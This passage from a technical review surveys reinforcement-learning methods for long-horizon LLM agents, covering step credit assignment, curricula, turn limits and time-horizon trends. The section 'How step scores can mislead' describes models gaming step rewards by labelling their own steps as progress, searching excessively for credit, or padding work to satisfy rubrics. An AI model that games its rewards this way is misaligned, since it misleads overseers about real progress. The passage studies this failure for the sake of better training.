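With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO completed 91.4% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. In WebShop it succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and needed about 5.8 steps per purchase instead of 7.8. Computing the hindsight scores took only about 8% of the training time, because the model scores finished text without generating any.

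It is less clear whether HCAPO beats GiGPO. Tan and colleagues took their GiGPO results from earlier work, including a score of 72.8% on WebShop. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* quotes 75.2% for the same model size and benchmark, and HCAPO's score lies between the two.

The method in that paper, GACA, keeps both of GiGPO's advantages but changes how much each one counts at every step:

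advantage = (1 − λ) × rollout advantage + λ × step advantage

λ = min(0.5 + 0.25*c*, 1)

Here *c* measures how surprising the model's response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for all the steps in the rollout. The step advantage gets 75% of the weight when a step's surprise is average (*c* = 1), and all of it when the surprise is at least twice the average (*c* ≥ 2).

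The reasoning is that a model tends to be uncertain when it could take several different actions, and comparing individual steps is most useful where the choice of action affects the result. To test whether surprise is linked to choice, the researchers took pairs of steps from the same rollout and sampled 32 new responses at each step. Two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising step and 10.4% of the time at the less surprising one. This confirms that the model's actions varied more at the more surprising steps, but not that the choice between them affected the result.

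In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GACA succeeded 96.9% of the time. Using only the rollout advantage gave 85.9%, using only the step advantage gave 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture gave 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each rollout lowered the success rate to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get the extra weight. The calculation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second update.

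GACA's score comes from one training run, at the checkpoint that did best in validation. The choice of checkpoint made little difference, since the final one scored 96.1%. The single run is a bigger concern, because repeated runs of HCAPO with the same size of model had a standard deviation of about four points in ALFWorld. GACA's lead over the best fixed mixture could therefore be partly luck.

### Longer searches

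GiGPO's advantage disappears on some longer tasks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require repeated searches of a fixed collection of documents. With Qwen3-8B, GiGPO scored 26.1% and GRPO 27.7%. The GiGPO agent stopped after an average of 6.7 turns and never opened any of the documents that the benchmark lists as relevant. But with Qwen3-32B, GiGPO scored 38.2% and GRPO 33.3%. On GAIA, however, with the small model Gemma4-E4B, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO 34.3%.

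Self-Credit, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, uses compaction as a source of step scores. In each summary, the model cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence, and it cites turns again at the end of the rollout. Each turn's advantage is then the rollout's advantage multiplied by a weight:

- In a successful rollout, a cited turn normally gets a boost.
- The boost is larger if at least two successful rollouts cite a similar turn and no failed rollout does.
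- There is no boost if both successful and failed rollouts cite a similar turn.
- In a failed rollout, a cited turn can get a larger penalty if at least two failed rollouts cite a similar turn and no successful one does.
- Turns that the model doesn't cite keep the ordinary advantage, except that summaries and final answers in successful rollouts count as cited.

Two searches count as similar if they return mostly the same documents. GiGPO requires identical observations, so this looser test should find more matches. Comparing across rollouts also limits cheating, because a model that cited every turn would otherwise earn a boost for all of them.

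| Method on BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| Compaction, with the same credit for every step | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Best other method | 32.1% | 41.4% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Self-Credit's rollouts averaged 38 to 39 turns. The comparison with plain compaction is the most informative because it shows that the gain doesn't come only from room for a longer search. But the test set has only 83 questions, so the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over the best other method is about five questions, averaged over three runs.

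The citations are a reasonable guide to which turns mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the important turns, and the 32-billion-parameter model's citations were scored from 0 to 100 on how many of those turns they included and how few others. They scored 71.7, compared with 60.1 for citing every turn and 44.7 for citing turns at random.

### Credit when every attempt fails

Most of these methods need a success before they have any credit to redistribute. If every rollout in a group fails, all the returns in GiGPO and HCAPO are zero, and Self-Credit multiplies an advantage of zero. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for partial progress.

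Their method starts from one reference solution per task. A language model breaks it into a list of points, such as the intermediate results in a mathematical proof. Another model then judges how many of these points an attempt has reached after each segment. If φ is that number, then

reward for a segment = φ after the segment − φ before it

If an attempt were rewarded only for the points it passed through, it would be penalized for finding a shorter route that skips some of them. The method therefore also counts a point as reached if the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so an attempt that gets the final answer gets credit for every point, whatever route it took. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy can always reach the answer, the best policy under these rewards is also the best under an outcome reward.

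Suppose a task has *n* stages and the model gets through each with probability *p*. With an outcome reward, the update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to *p*^(*n*/2). At *p* = 0.9, going from 20 stages to 100 makes the ratio about 68 times smaller. The ratio grows only with the square root of the number of rollouts averaged, so offsetting that drop would take about 4,600 times as many rollouts. With segment rewards, the ratio stays roughly constant as the task gets longer if each stage depends on the one before, and improves if the stages are independent.

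Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on artificial mathematics problems showed the same tendency. The table gives success rates by the number of operations a problem required.

| What training rewarded | 8 operations | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points reached, scored once per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |
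| Whether each segment was logically sound | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

Scoring partial work once at the end, as QwenGyre does, helped on problems of medium length, but only segment scores helped on the longest ones. The gain on the longest problems nearly vanished when the outcome reward was not added to the point rewards, or when the advantages were divided by the standard deviation, as is normal in GRPO.

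Fu and colleagues selected 382 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 of its attempts. With outcome rewards, only about 0.2% of attempts gave the model something to learn from, because nearly all of them got the same score of zero. With progressive point matching, about 95% did, although most of them still failed. Training with this method on attempts of up to 4,096 tokens raised the model's success rate per attempt from 0.4% to 3.5% when it was allowed 16,384 tokens. GRPO produced no improvement.

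The method is harder to apply to agents because it needs a reference solution, which is scarce for long tasks, and assumes that progress is never lost. That assumption holds in mathematics, where a proved lemma can always be used again, but an agent can break a working parsing function 50 steps after writing it. The judge would have to keep checking whether earlier points still hold. Fu and colleagues leave agentic coding to future work.

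### Giving up on step credit

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, make the opposite choice. Their method belongs to a family called evolution strategies. It adds random noise to all the model's weights to make a set of slightly different models, lets each attempt the task, and moves the original weights towards the variants that did well:

new weights = old weights + (α/*G*) × Σ *R̂*ᵢ *ε*ᵢ

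Here *G* is the number of variants, *ε*ᵢ is the noise in variant *i*, and *R̂*ᵢ is its reward, normalized like a GRPO advantage. The constant α sets the size of the update. If each of the four attempts at the date-library repair had come from a different variant, the noise in the successful variant would get a weight of +1.73 and the noise in each of the others −0.58, without any step being scored.

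The argument for this is that an ordinary reinforcement learning update adds up a noisy term for every step, so its variance grows with the rollout's length, while a variant's noise is chosen only once per rollout. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Sudoku puzzles that required at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, with a reward only for a complete solution. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 32 puzzles of each length and tested it on another 32.

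| Method | 5 moves | 10 moves | 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Agentic ESOpt | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

Agentic ESOpt led only on the longest puzzles, as the theory predicts, but its 12.5-point lead is just four of the 32 puzzles. PPO's collapse shows a risk of relying on a critic. With so few successes at 15 moves, its critic never learned to predict the result, so its step advantages were useless.

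The practical case for the method is stronger. It doesn't compute gradients, so training needs only as much memory as running the model. In this experiment, that was 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 58.9 for GRPO. The lower memory use let Zheng and colleagues train all the weights of a 27-billion-parameter web agent on four chips, which raised its success rate on 165 browser tasks from 29.5% to 36.2%. They couldn't run reinforcement learning on the same hardware for comparison.

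Evolution strategies don't solve the exploration problem, because the normalized rewards are all zero if every variant fails. The variance argument also applies only to the noise that comes from length. One score per variant is very little information for adjusting billions of weights, and too few variants can make training fail. A simpler version of the method solved about 3% of the 15-move puzzles with 8 variants and 23% with 16.

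### How step scores can mislead

Scoring steps by the wrong criterion can work less well than not scoring them at all. In the mathematics experiment above, rewarding segments for being logically sound gave lower success rates than rewarding only the final answer, at all three lengths. A segment can be sound without helping to solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when a model scored its own steps. In their method, Self-Guide, the model writes a short assessment before each action and labels its progress as positive (+0.1), neutral (0) or negative (−0.1). Training adds the sum of these labels to the rollout's reward. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 39.7% of the time when the labels counted towards the reward from the start, and 49.2% when it wrote the assessments but the labels didn't count. The labels helped when the researchers waited for the assessments to improve and phased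 in the added reward from update 40. Success then reached 53.2%, or 56.3% if they also phased it out towards the end of training.

Such a reward can score a failed attempt higher than a successful one. In WebShop, where an episode can last 15 steps, a model that fails but labels every step positive gets 0.1 per step, or 1.5 in total. A model that succeeds in four steps gets 1 for success and 0.4 for its labels, or only 1.4. In a 200-step job, the labels could add up to 20. Phasing out the reward for labels leaves only the reward for success by the end of training.

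Models do learn to collect credit for steps without finishing the task. When Yin and colleagues removed the penalty for turns cited only in failed rollouts, their 8-billion-parameter model searched excessively and didn't commit to an answer. Its score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, below that of plain GRPO. Progressive point matching partly protects against this because no number of intermediate points is worth more than reaching the answer. But that guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, and a model that almost never reaches the answer can still increase its reward by collecting easy points.

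Chen and colleagues also warn that developers may train and evaluate agents with the same idea of progress. If a rubric gives credit for writing many tests, a model trained on it will write many tests, and an evaluation based on a similar rubric will show an improvement even if the software is no better. The main results above are less affected because they are based on completed tasks or correct final answers. The problem is more serious for work such as legal memos, where a rubric may be the only measure of success.

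### The lengths tested so far

Most of the evidence comes from small models and short tasks.

| Method | Model size (billions of parameters) | Length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 1.5 to 7 | about 6 steps per purchase in WebShop |
| GACA | 1.5 and 7 | at most 50 steps in ALFWorld, 15 in WebShop |
| Self-Guide | 1.7 to 7 | at most 50 steps |
| Self-Credit | 8 and 32 | 38 to 39 turns on average in BrowseComp-Plus |
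| Progressive point matching | 1.7 and 4 | up to 8,192 tokens on hard mathematics problems |
| Agentic ESOpt | 4 in Sudoku, 27 on the web | 15 to 45 turns in the longest puzzles |

None of these papers reports rollouts that last an hour. In GACA's ALFWorld experiments, a whole update, including 128 rollouts, took about six minutes, so no single rollout can have taken longer than that.

Hilton and colleagues' result suggests that scoring individual steps should help more on longer tasks, because the noise from crediting the wrong steps grows with the length of the task. But good step scores are also harder to get on longer tasks. Two agents that have each written 20 files will rarely be in the same state, so their next steps are hard to compare, and a judge has to follow far more history to tell whether an edit helped.

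The multi-hour training runs at Alibaba and the five-hour team episodes of Avalon-M1 gave every step in a rollout the same advantage, and their scores still improved. GLM-5.2's training uses finer credit from a critic, but this was adopted to cope with compaction, so it doesn't show how much the finer credit contributed.

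## Training on shorter tasks to succeed at longer ones

A developer can train the model on shorter tasks, where rollouts use less compute and succeed more often, and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. For the date library, that might mean training the agent on jobs of 20 or 50 steps and then giving it one of 200.

### Puzzles that differ only in length

Long tasks tend to be harder than short ones in other ways too, so length may not be the reason when training on them fails. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length with puzzles, varying the number of moves each one needed while keeping its rules and the kind of reasoning the same. One was Sudoku, where more empty cells mean more moves. Another was Rush Hour, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until one of them can get out.

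Task length alone was enough to make training severely unstable. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the research, reports that performance collapsed during training on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, but not on shorter ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to exploration and credit assignment, two problems described earlier.

A further test makes it less likely that training collapsed because the model, mainly the small Qwen3-1.7B, was too weak for the harder puzzles. According to labindex's note on the work, *horizon length*, training also eventually collapsed when the researchers shortened the horizon and then artificially lengthened it again. A model that can solve a puzzle in a few large moves already has the knowledge to solve it in many small ones.

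Training on single moves can make agents take more turns to finish a task. In Sudoku experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that agents trained with GRPO used more and more turns beyond the minimum as training went on.

### Combined moves and subgoals

Kim and colleagues stabilized training by reducing the number of decisions the model had to make before receiving a reward. They either let the model combine several moves in one response, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once, or divided the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 box. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports better performance on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation.

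Combining moves in one response reduces only some kinds of error. Suppose each response has a 1% chance of a slip that has nothing to do with the puzzle, such as a badly formatted command. The model has a 74% chance of avoiding all such slips if it fills 30 cells one per response, and a 90% chance if it fills three per response. But if the model works out each cell correctly 98% of the time, it gets three cells right 94% of the time, whether it fills them in one response or three.

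The model also gets less feedback when it combines moves. An agent that edits three files before running any tests may build the second and third edits on a mistake in the first. WisPaper reports that letting the model choose how many moves to combine worked better than fixing the number, and the reduced feedback may be why. A model that must always combine three moves has to guess when it can be sure of only one cell.

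Rewarding subgoals makes successes more frequent. At 90% accuracy per cell, a model fills 27 cells without an error about 6% of the time, but it fills the first nine correctly about 39% of the time. If completing a box earns a reward, far more rollouts contain a success to reinforce.

Related evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recordings without practising. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested such methods on data sets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many still levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the researchers identify the horizon as the main cause.

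Models trained with fewer decisions also did better on puzzles longer than the ones they practised on. Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalization. According to WisPaper, a model that practised on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

The *p*ᵀ formula predicts this if longer puzzles need only more moves of the same kind. Suppose training raises step accuracy from 98% to 99.5%. The success rate then rises from 60% to 88% on 25-move puzzles and from 40% to 80% on 45-move puzzles, although the model never practised on the longer ones.

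### Chains of grade-school problems

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems by linking short ones. In one example, the model must first work out what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, which is $10. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the model must find how much more money Betty needs to buy it, which is $5. In the third, James sends a letter with that number of pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must find how many pages he writes in a year. The model receives the whole chain at once and gets a reward only for the correct final answer, 1,040.

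The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-3B trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. A progression from easy to hard like this is called a curriculum. The table compares this one with other ways of using the same computing power.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
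| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Growing chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Each stage made the next one easier to learn. Training on chains of up to three problems raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so the model had more successes to learn from when it started training on chains of four. The final model also solved 2% to 4% of chains of six to eight problems, which were longer than any it had trained on, up from less than 1% before training.

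More practice on single problems hardly helped with chains. With independent errors, the original model's 82.8% on single problems would mean 68.5% on chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance *s*ⱼ that everything is still right after problem *j* as

*s*ⱼ = *p* × σⱼ × *s*ⱼ₋₁

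Here *p* is the accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ is how reliably the model handles the extra demands at position *j*. Applying this formula to the table shows that σ₂ rose from about 0.51 to 0.79. The improvement in *p* alone would have raised success on chains of two only to about 38%. However, σ₅ stayed at about 0.6.

Some of the skill carried over to quite different problems. The average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half of the 30 questions to about three. After training on single problems, the average was 6.9%. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

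### The cost of starting with long chains

Motwani and colleagues also worked out why lengthening the chains during training should take fewer rollouts. When training rewards only the final answer, the number of rollouts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length, as in the analysis behind progressive point matching. If the model gets each problem right 80% of the time, a chain of 40 takes about 87 times as many rollouts as a chain of 20.

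A curriculum avoids this by moving to longer chains only when the model has nearly mastered the current length. To have an even chance of completing a chain of 20 problems, the model must get each one right 96.6% of the time, and this rises to 98.3% for a chain of 40. Doubling the length therefore halves the allowed error rate, which roughly doubles the number of rollouts needed per update. As a result, total compute grows as a power of the length instead of exponentially. According to the analysis, rewarding every correct step would give the same improvement, but someone would have to check the steps.

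The experiment did not follow the rule that the theory assumes, because each stage ended after 200 updates whether or not the model had mastered it. A 50% chance of solving a chain of five would require about 87% accuracy on each problem, but the final model solved only 58.5% of chains of two, which implies about 68% accuracy on the second problem after a correct first one. The theory therefore explains why the order of training matters, but it doesn't predict the size of the gains in the table.

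### Linked problems for a stronger model

*R-HORIZON* (2025) describes a similar way of linking problems and uses it first to test existing models. A chain counts as solved only if every answer in it is correct. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the AIME 2025 competition but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 51% of those chains.

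How far accuracy fell below what independent errors would predict depended on the problems. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 93.7% on single AIME 2024 problems to 69.2% on chains of five, close to the predicted 72%. On AIME 2025, it fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, compared with a prediction of 67%.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Unless noted, the reward depended only on the last answer.

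| Training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, chains of 2 | MATH500, single | MATH500, chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 16.4% | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 65.4% | 34.1% | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of two, all answers must be right | 64.6% | 38.8% | 95.0% | 26.8% |
| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 94.6% | 50.6% |

The last column contains some of the best evidence for and against carry-over from shorter tasks to longer ones. Training on single problems improved scores on single problems but slightly lowered them on chains of eight. Training on chains of four raised the success rate on chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%, not far below the 64% expected if errors were independent.

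Part of this may be a fairly simple skill. Models often stopped early and answered only some of the problems, so practice on chains may mainly have taught them to finish.

Unlike in *h1*, the chains here didn't have to get longer during training. The model learned from chains of two or four from the start, and a random mixture of one to four worked about as well as chains of four alone. One likely reason is that the researchers kept only chains on which they expected more than 25% success, whereas the much weaker model in *h1* initially solved 3.6% of chains of five. A curriculum seems to matter most when the model can rarely complete the full task at first.

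In both projects, the model writes one long answer and nothing in its environment changes. That makes these chains much simpler than building a library, where a command can fail or overwrite a file.

### Turn limits that grow with skill

Most real tasks don't come in a neat series of lengths, so some developers limit how long the agent may work instead. Liu and colleagues raised the limit from two hours to four and then six. Deciding when to raise the limit and where to stop is difficult.

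Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, first measured how raising the limit on turns affects an agent's scores. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including email and payments. With a limit of 10 turns, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 17% in validation, counting the best of eight attempts. With 30 turns it scored about 60%, and raising the limit to as many as 60 turns brought no further gain. On BFCL, a benchmark in which agents call software functions over several turns, scores levelled off at a limit of about 20 turns.

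Elastic Horizon sets the limit from the agent's own successes. It takes the last 100 successful rollouts and finds the length that 90% of them did not exceed, P90. It then moves the limit a tenth of the way towards a target ten turns above that:

new limit = 0.9 × old limit + 0.1 × (P90 + 10)

If the limit is 15 turns and P90 is 12, the target is 22 and the new limit is 15.7. The limit can also fall, which fixed schedules don't allow. Whether the limit started at 10 or 50 turns, it settled within the range where scores had levelled off. The table gives average success rates for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

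| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Raised in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

With the larger model on AppWorld, Elastic Horizon used 25% fewer tokens per update than ordinary GRPO around the middle of training. Near the end, it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most. With Elastic Horizon, the smaller model needed 28% fewer tokens in total to reach a success rate of 50%. That rate presumably counts the best of eight attempts, since the model's average ended at 39.5%.

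The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a fixed limit of about 30 turns. A developer who had run the first experiment would choose a limit near that for AppWorld, though finding it requires training several models.

The rule can also exclude long tasks, because it uses only successful rollouts. Suppose nearly all of an agent's successes take about 12 turns, but a few tasks need 60. The limit will settle near 22, so the long tasks will always fail and never produce the successes that would raise it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one limit for all tasks may be too low for the hard ones. A developer would probably need separate limits to train on jobs as different as a 20-step repair and a 200-step library.

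*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit on tool calls on a fixed schedule while training a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The limit was 25 calls for the first five updates, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. Generating the rollouts took an average of 14.8 minutes per update in the first stage and 25.3 minutes after that.

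The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, so most rollouts stayed far below the final limit. Still, allowing more turns seems to help on hard questions. On BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of such research questions, the trained agent scored 42.3% in validation with 75 turns and 35.7% in the main evaluation with 50.

For comparison, the researchers started another run with a limit of 75 turns. Its early scores were about the same as with 25 turns, and then they fell. Tai and colleagues take this as support for raising the limit gradually, but the agent was also trained to copy a teacher model throughout the run. Scores in a 25-turn run fell too when the copying continued, so the decline may have had little to do with the limit. There is firmer evidence that, at the start of training, the larger limit increased the compute needed for rollouts without making the agent better.

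### Starting near the end

A model can also practise on a short part of a long task. If it always starts at the beginning, a turn limit means it practises only the opening, so a reverse curriculum starts it near the end.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) starts with a recording of a successful run. For the date library, the harness might restore the files and context as they were at step 190 and let the model finish the job. Once the model succeeds reliably from there, training moves the start to step 180, then 170, and eventually to the beginning. At each stage, the model only has to learn a few new steps before it reaches a part of the task it can already complete.

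The model gets credit for those new steps separately from credit for finishing. Suppose the library has an import error and the model tries four short openings. One moves the parsing file to the right folder, and the other three make the same unnecessary rewrite. The model then tries to finish the job twice from each of the two resulting states. It succeeds both times after the move and once after the rewrite.

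The move has a completion rate of 1 and the rewrite 0.5, and the average over the four openings is 0.625. The move therefore gets an advantage of +0.375 and the rewrite −0.125. Each attempt to finish is then compared only with the other attempt from the same state. After the rewrite, the successful attempt gets +1 and the failed one −1. Both attempts after the move succeeded, so both get zero.

A model that practises only along recorded runs rarely sees the states its own mistakes lead to, which is also a weakness of behaviour cloning. The model's behaviour also became less varied. By the end of the reverse stage in WebShop, in 46% of groups, all eight openings led to the same state. Du and colleagues therefore add a forward stage, in which the model starts from the beginning and practises from wherever its own actions take it.

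On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 68.8% of the time after the reverse stage alone and 74.7% after both stages. Adding the separate advantages to both stages raised this to 80.2%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO and 65.0% for GiGPO. On ALFWorld, the full method scored 90.1%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 86.7% for GiGPO.

These comparisons favour the new method somewhat. It learns from successful recordings, which GRPO and GiGPO don't need, and the scores for those two come from earlier work. The tasks are also short, with at most 15 turns in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld.

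The method needs at least one successful recording per training task, and such recordings are scarce for tasks that take several hours. It also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy for a folder of files and much harder for a live website. The method shortens rollouts less as training proceeds, because the starting point moves earlier in the task. By the time it reaches step 10, each rollout is nearly full length again.

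### When skill on short tasks carries over

Training on a shorter task most plausibly helps with a longer one when the longer task repeats the same decisions. The Sudoku results fit this, as does the jump from chains of four to chains of eight. If the date library needs 30 small functions that don't affect one another, practice writing five of them should help with all 30.

The shorter task has to include whatever connects the steps of the longer one. Training on single mathematics problems gave the models no practice at using one answer in the next problem, and better scores on single problems did little to improve performance on chains of them. Repetition isn't always enough either. Nie and colleagues trained a model until it completed every 4-step table workflow, but it completed none with 16 steps.

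Skill doesn't carry over to reasoning the model has never practised. WisPaper reports that the Sudoku models coped with longer puzzles but struggled with new solving techniques, such as the X-Wing, in which a player rules out a digit by comparing two rows and two columns. Practice on shorter tasks makes a model more accurate at the moves it knows, but those moves alone can't solve a puzzle that needs an X-Wing.

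Long tasks also contain decisions whose consequences appear only later. At step 5, the agent building the date library decides how to represent a date. A representation without time zones may work in a 20-step exercise that ends when the parser passes its tests, but in the full job it may force a rewrite at step 150. The short exercise gives the same reward to designs with and without time zones, so practicing on it won't teach the model to include them.

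*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows that when an agent learns from recordings, training on fixed-length segments can lose information that the agent cannot recover. Rewarding subgoals carries a similar risk if the test for a subgoal doesn't check for what later steps will need.

Current agents do seem weaker at this kind of judgement. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) compared agents with a person on long visual puzzles. The agents kept track of a puzzle's state at least as well as the person, but were worse at judging which options a move would leave open. On one level of a puzzle about removing boards, the person changed the opening after a failure and finished on the third attempt. The model Astra, which could also run code, reached the same dead end in its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. The comparison includes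 only one person, so it is suggestive at best.

Noticing an old mistake is another skill that agents can't learn from short tasks. In a 20-step exercise, no error is more than 20 steps old. In a longer task, the parser from step 40 might confuse days and months and cause a test to fail at step 150. The agent then has to suspect code it has treated as finished for a hundred steps. The models in *R-HORIZON* had trouble with a much simpler version of this. They often checked their work on the current problem but failed to find errors in previous ones.

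A developer could start some rollouts from states with a known mistake far back in the history. The model would then practise finding old errors without having to work for hours before each attempt. A reverse curriculum doesn't provide this practice on its own, since it starts the model in states that led to success.

The over-persistence that Dang and colleagues found suggests that the length of practice also affects when a model stops. On a task with the text editor Vim, raising the limit on recordings from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens lengthened the average attempt from 13 steps to 23. Successes fell from five in eight to three in eight, though the drop could be due to chance.

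Training on mostly short tasks and some long ones may be a reasonable compromise. Motwani and colleagues trained models on chains of grade-school problems, keeping the total number of examples fixed but varying the share of each length. Models trained on a mix weighted moderately towards short chains did as well on long chains as those trained on equal shares, though they needed more training. Long tasks are expensive to create, so the extra training will often be worthwhile. However, even the long chains contained no design decision that could go wrong a hundred steps later.

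## How agents reached tasks of many hours all the same

If short tasks teach a model only part of what long ones need, developers have to train on long tasks as well, and that costs more. This once seemed a good reason to expect agents to master long tasks slowly. The argument has three premises:

1. A model becomes good at long tasks only by training on long tasks.
2. The cost of that training grows at least in proportion to the length of the tasks.
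3. The computing power that developers can spend on it grows at a limited rate.

If all three premises are true, the length of tasks that agents can complete will grow no faster than computing power. It has grown much faster, so at least one premise is wrong or incomplete.

### Cotra's horizon argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. In simplified form, the estimate is

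training compute = compute per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of samples

The effective horizon length is how many seconds of experience the model needs, on average, before its developer can tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. When a model predicts the next word of a text, the right answer comes immediately, so the horizon is about a second. When it runs a project for a month, the horizon could be close to a month. Other things being equal, a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much training compute as a one-second horizon, and a 27-hour horizon takes about 97,000 times as much.

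Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 30 years and gave each range some probability. The short end covered the possibility that training mostly on short horizons would be enough, so the first premise was already in doubt in 2020.

Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" differently from Cotra, to mean a number of steps of search. The amount of training needed grows exponentially with their horizon, but only in proportion to Cotra's.

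### Time horizons since 2025

In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase every year.

The computing power used to train leading models has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If time horizons had grown only that fast, they would have reached six to ten hours by November 2026.

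The trend alone doesn't show which premise failed. Suppose total computing power grew eightfold over those 20 months, while the share used for reinforcement learning rose from 1% to 30%. Computing power for reinforcement learning would then have grown 240-fold, more than enough to train agents on tasks 27 times as long. In that case the first two premises could be true, and only the third would have failed. That failure would be temporary, because a share that has already reached 30% can't grow 30-fold again.

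The 27-hour figure means that the model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take skilled humans 27 hours. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a program can check. A model with this time horizon can't necessarily do 27 hours' worth of work in every office job, or do the work reliably.

The exact figure is uncertain because timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, included 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an error range of about 3 to 12 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

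ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all off by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that the reanalysis couldn't test and that might change the doubling time as well.

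A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain the growth since March 2025.

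Horizons grew at a similar rate on a separate machine-learning benchmark. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that they doubled about every 4.8 months from 2023 to early 2026. It estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, roughly three times the estimate from METR's tasks, so the rate of growth is much better established than any single horizon.

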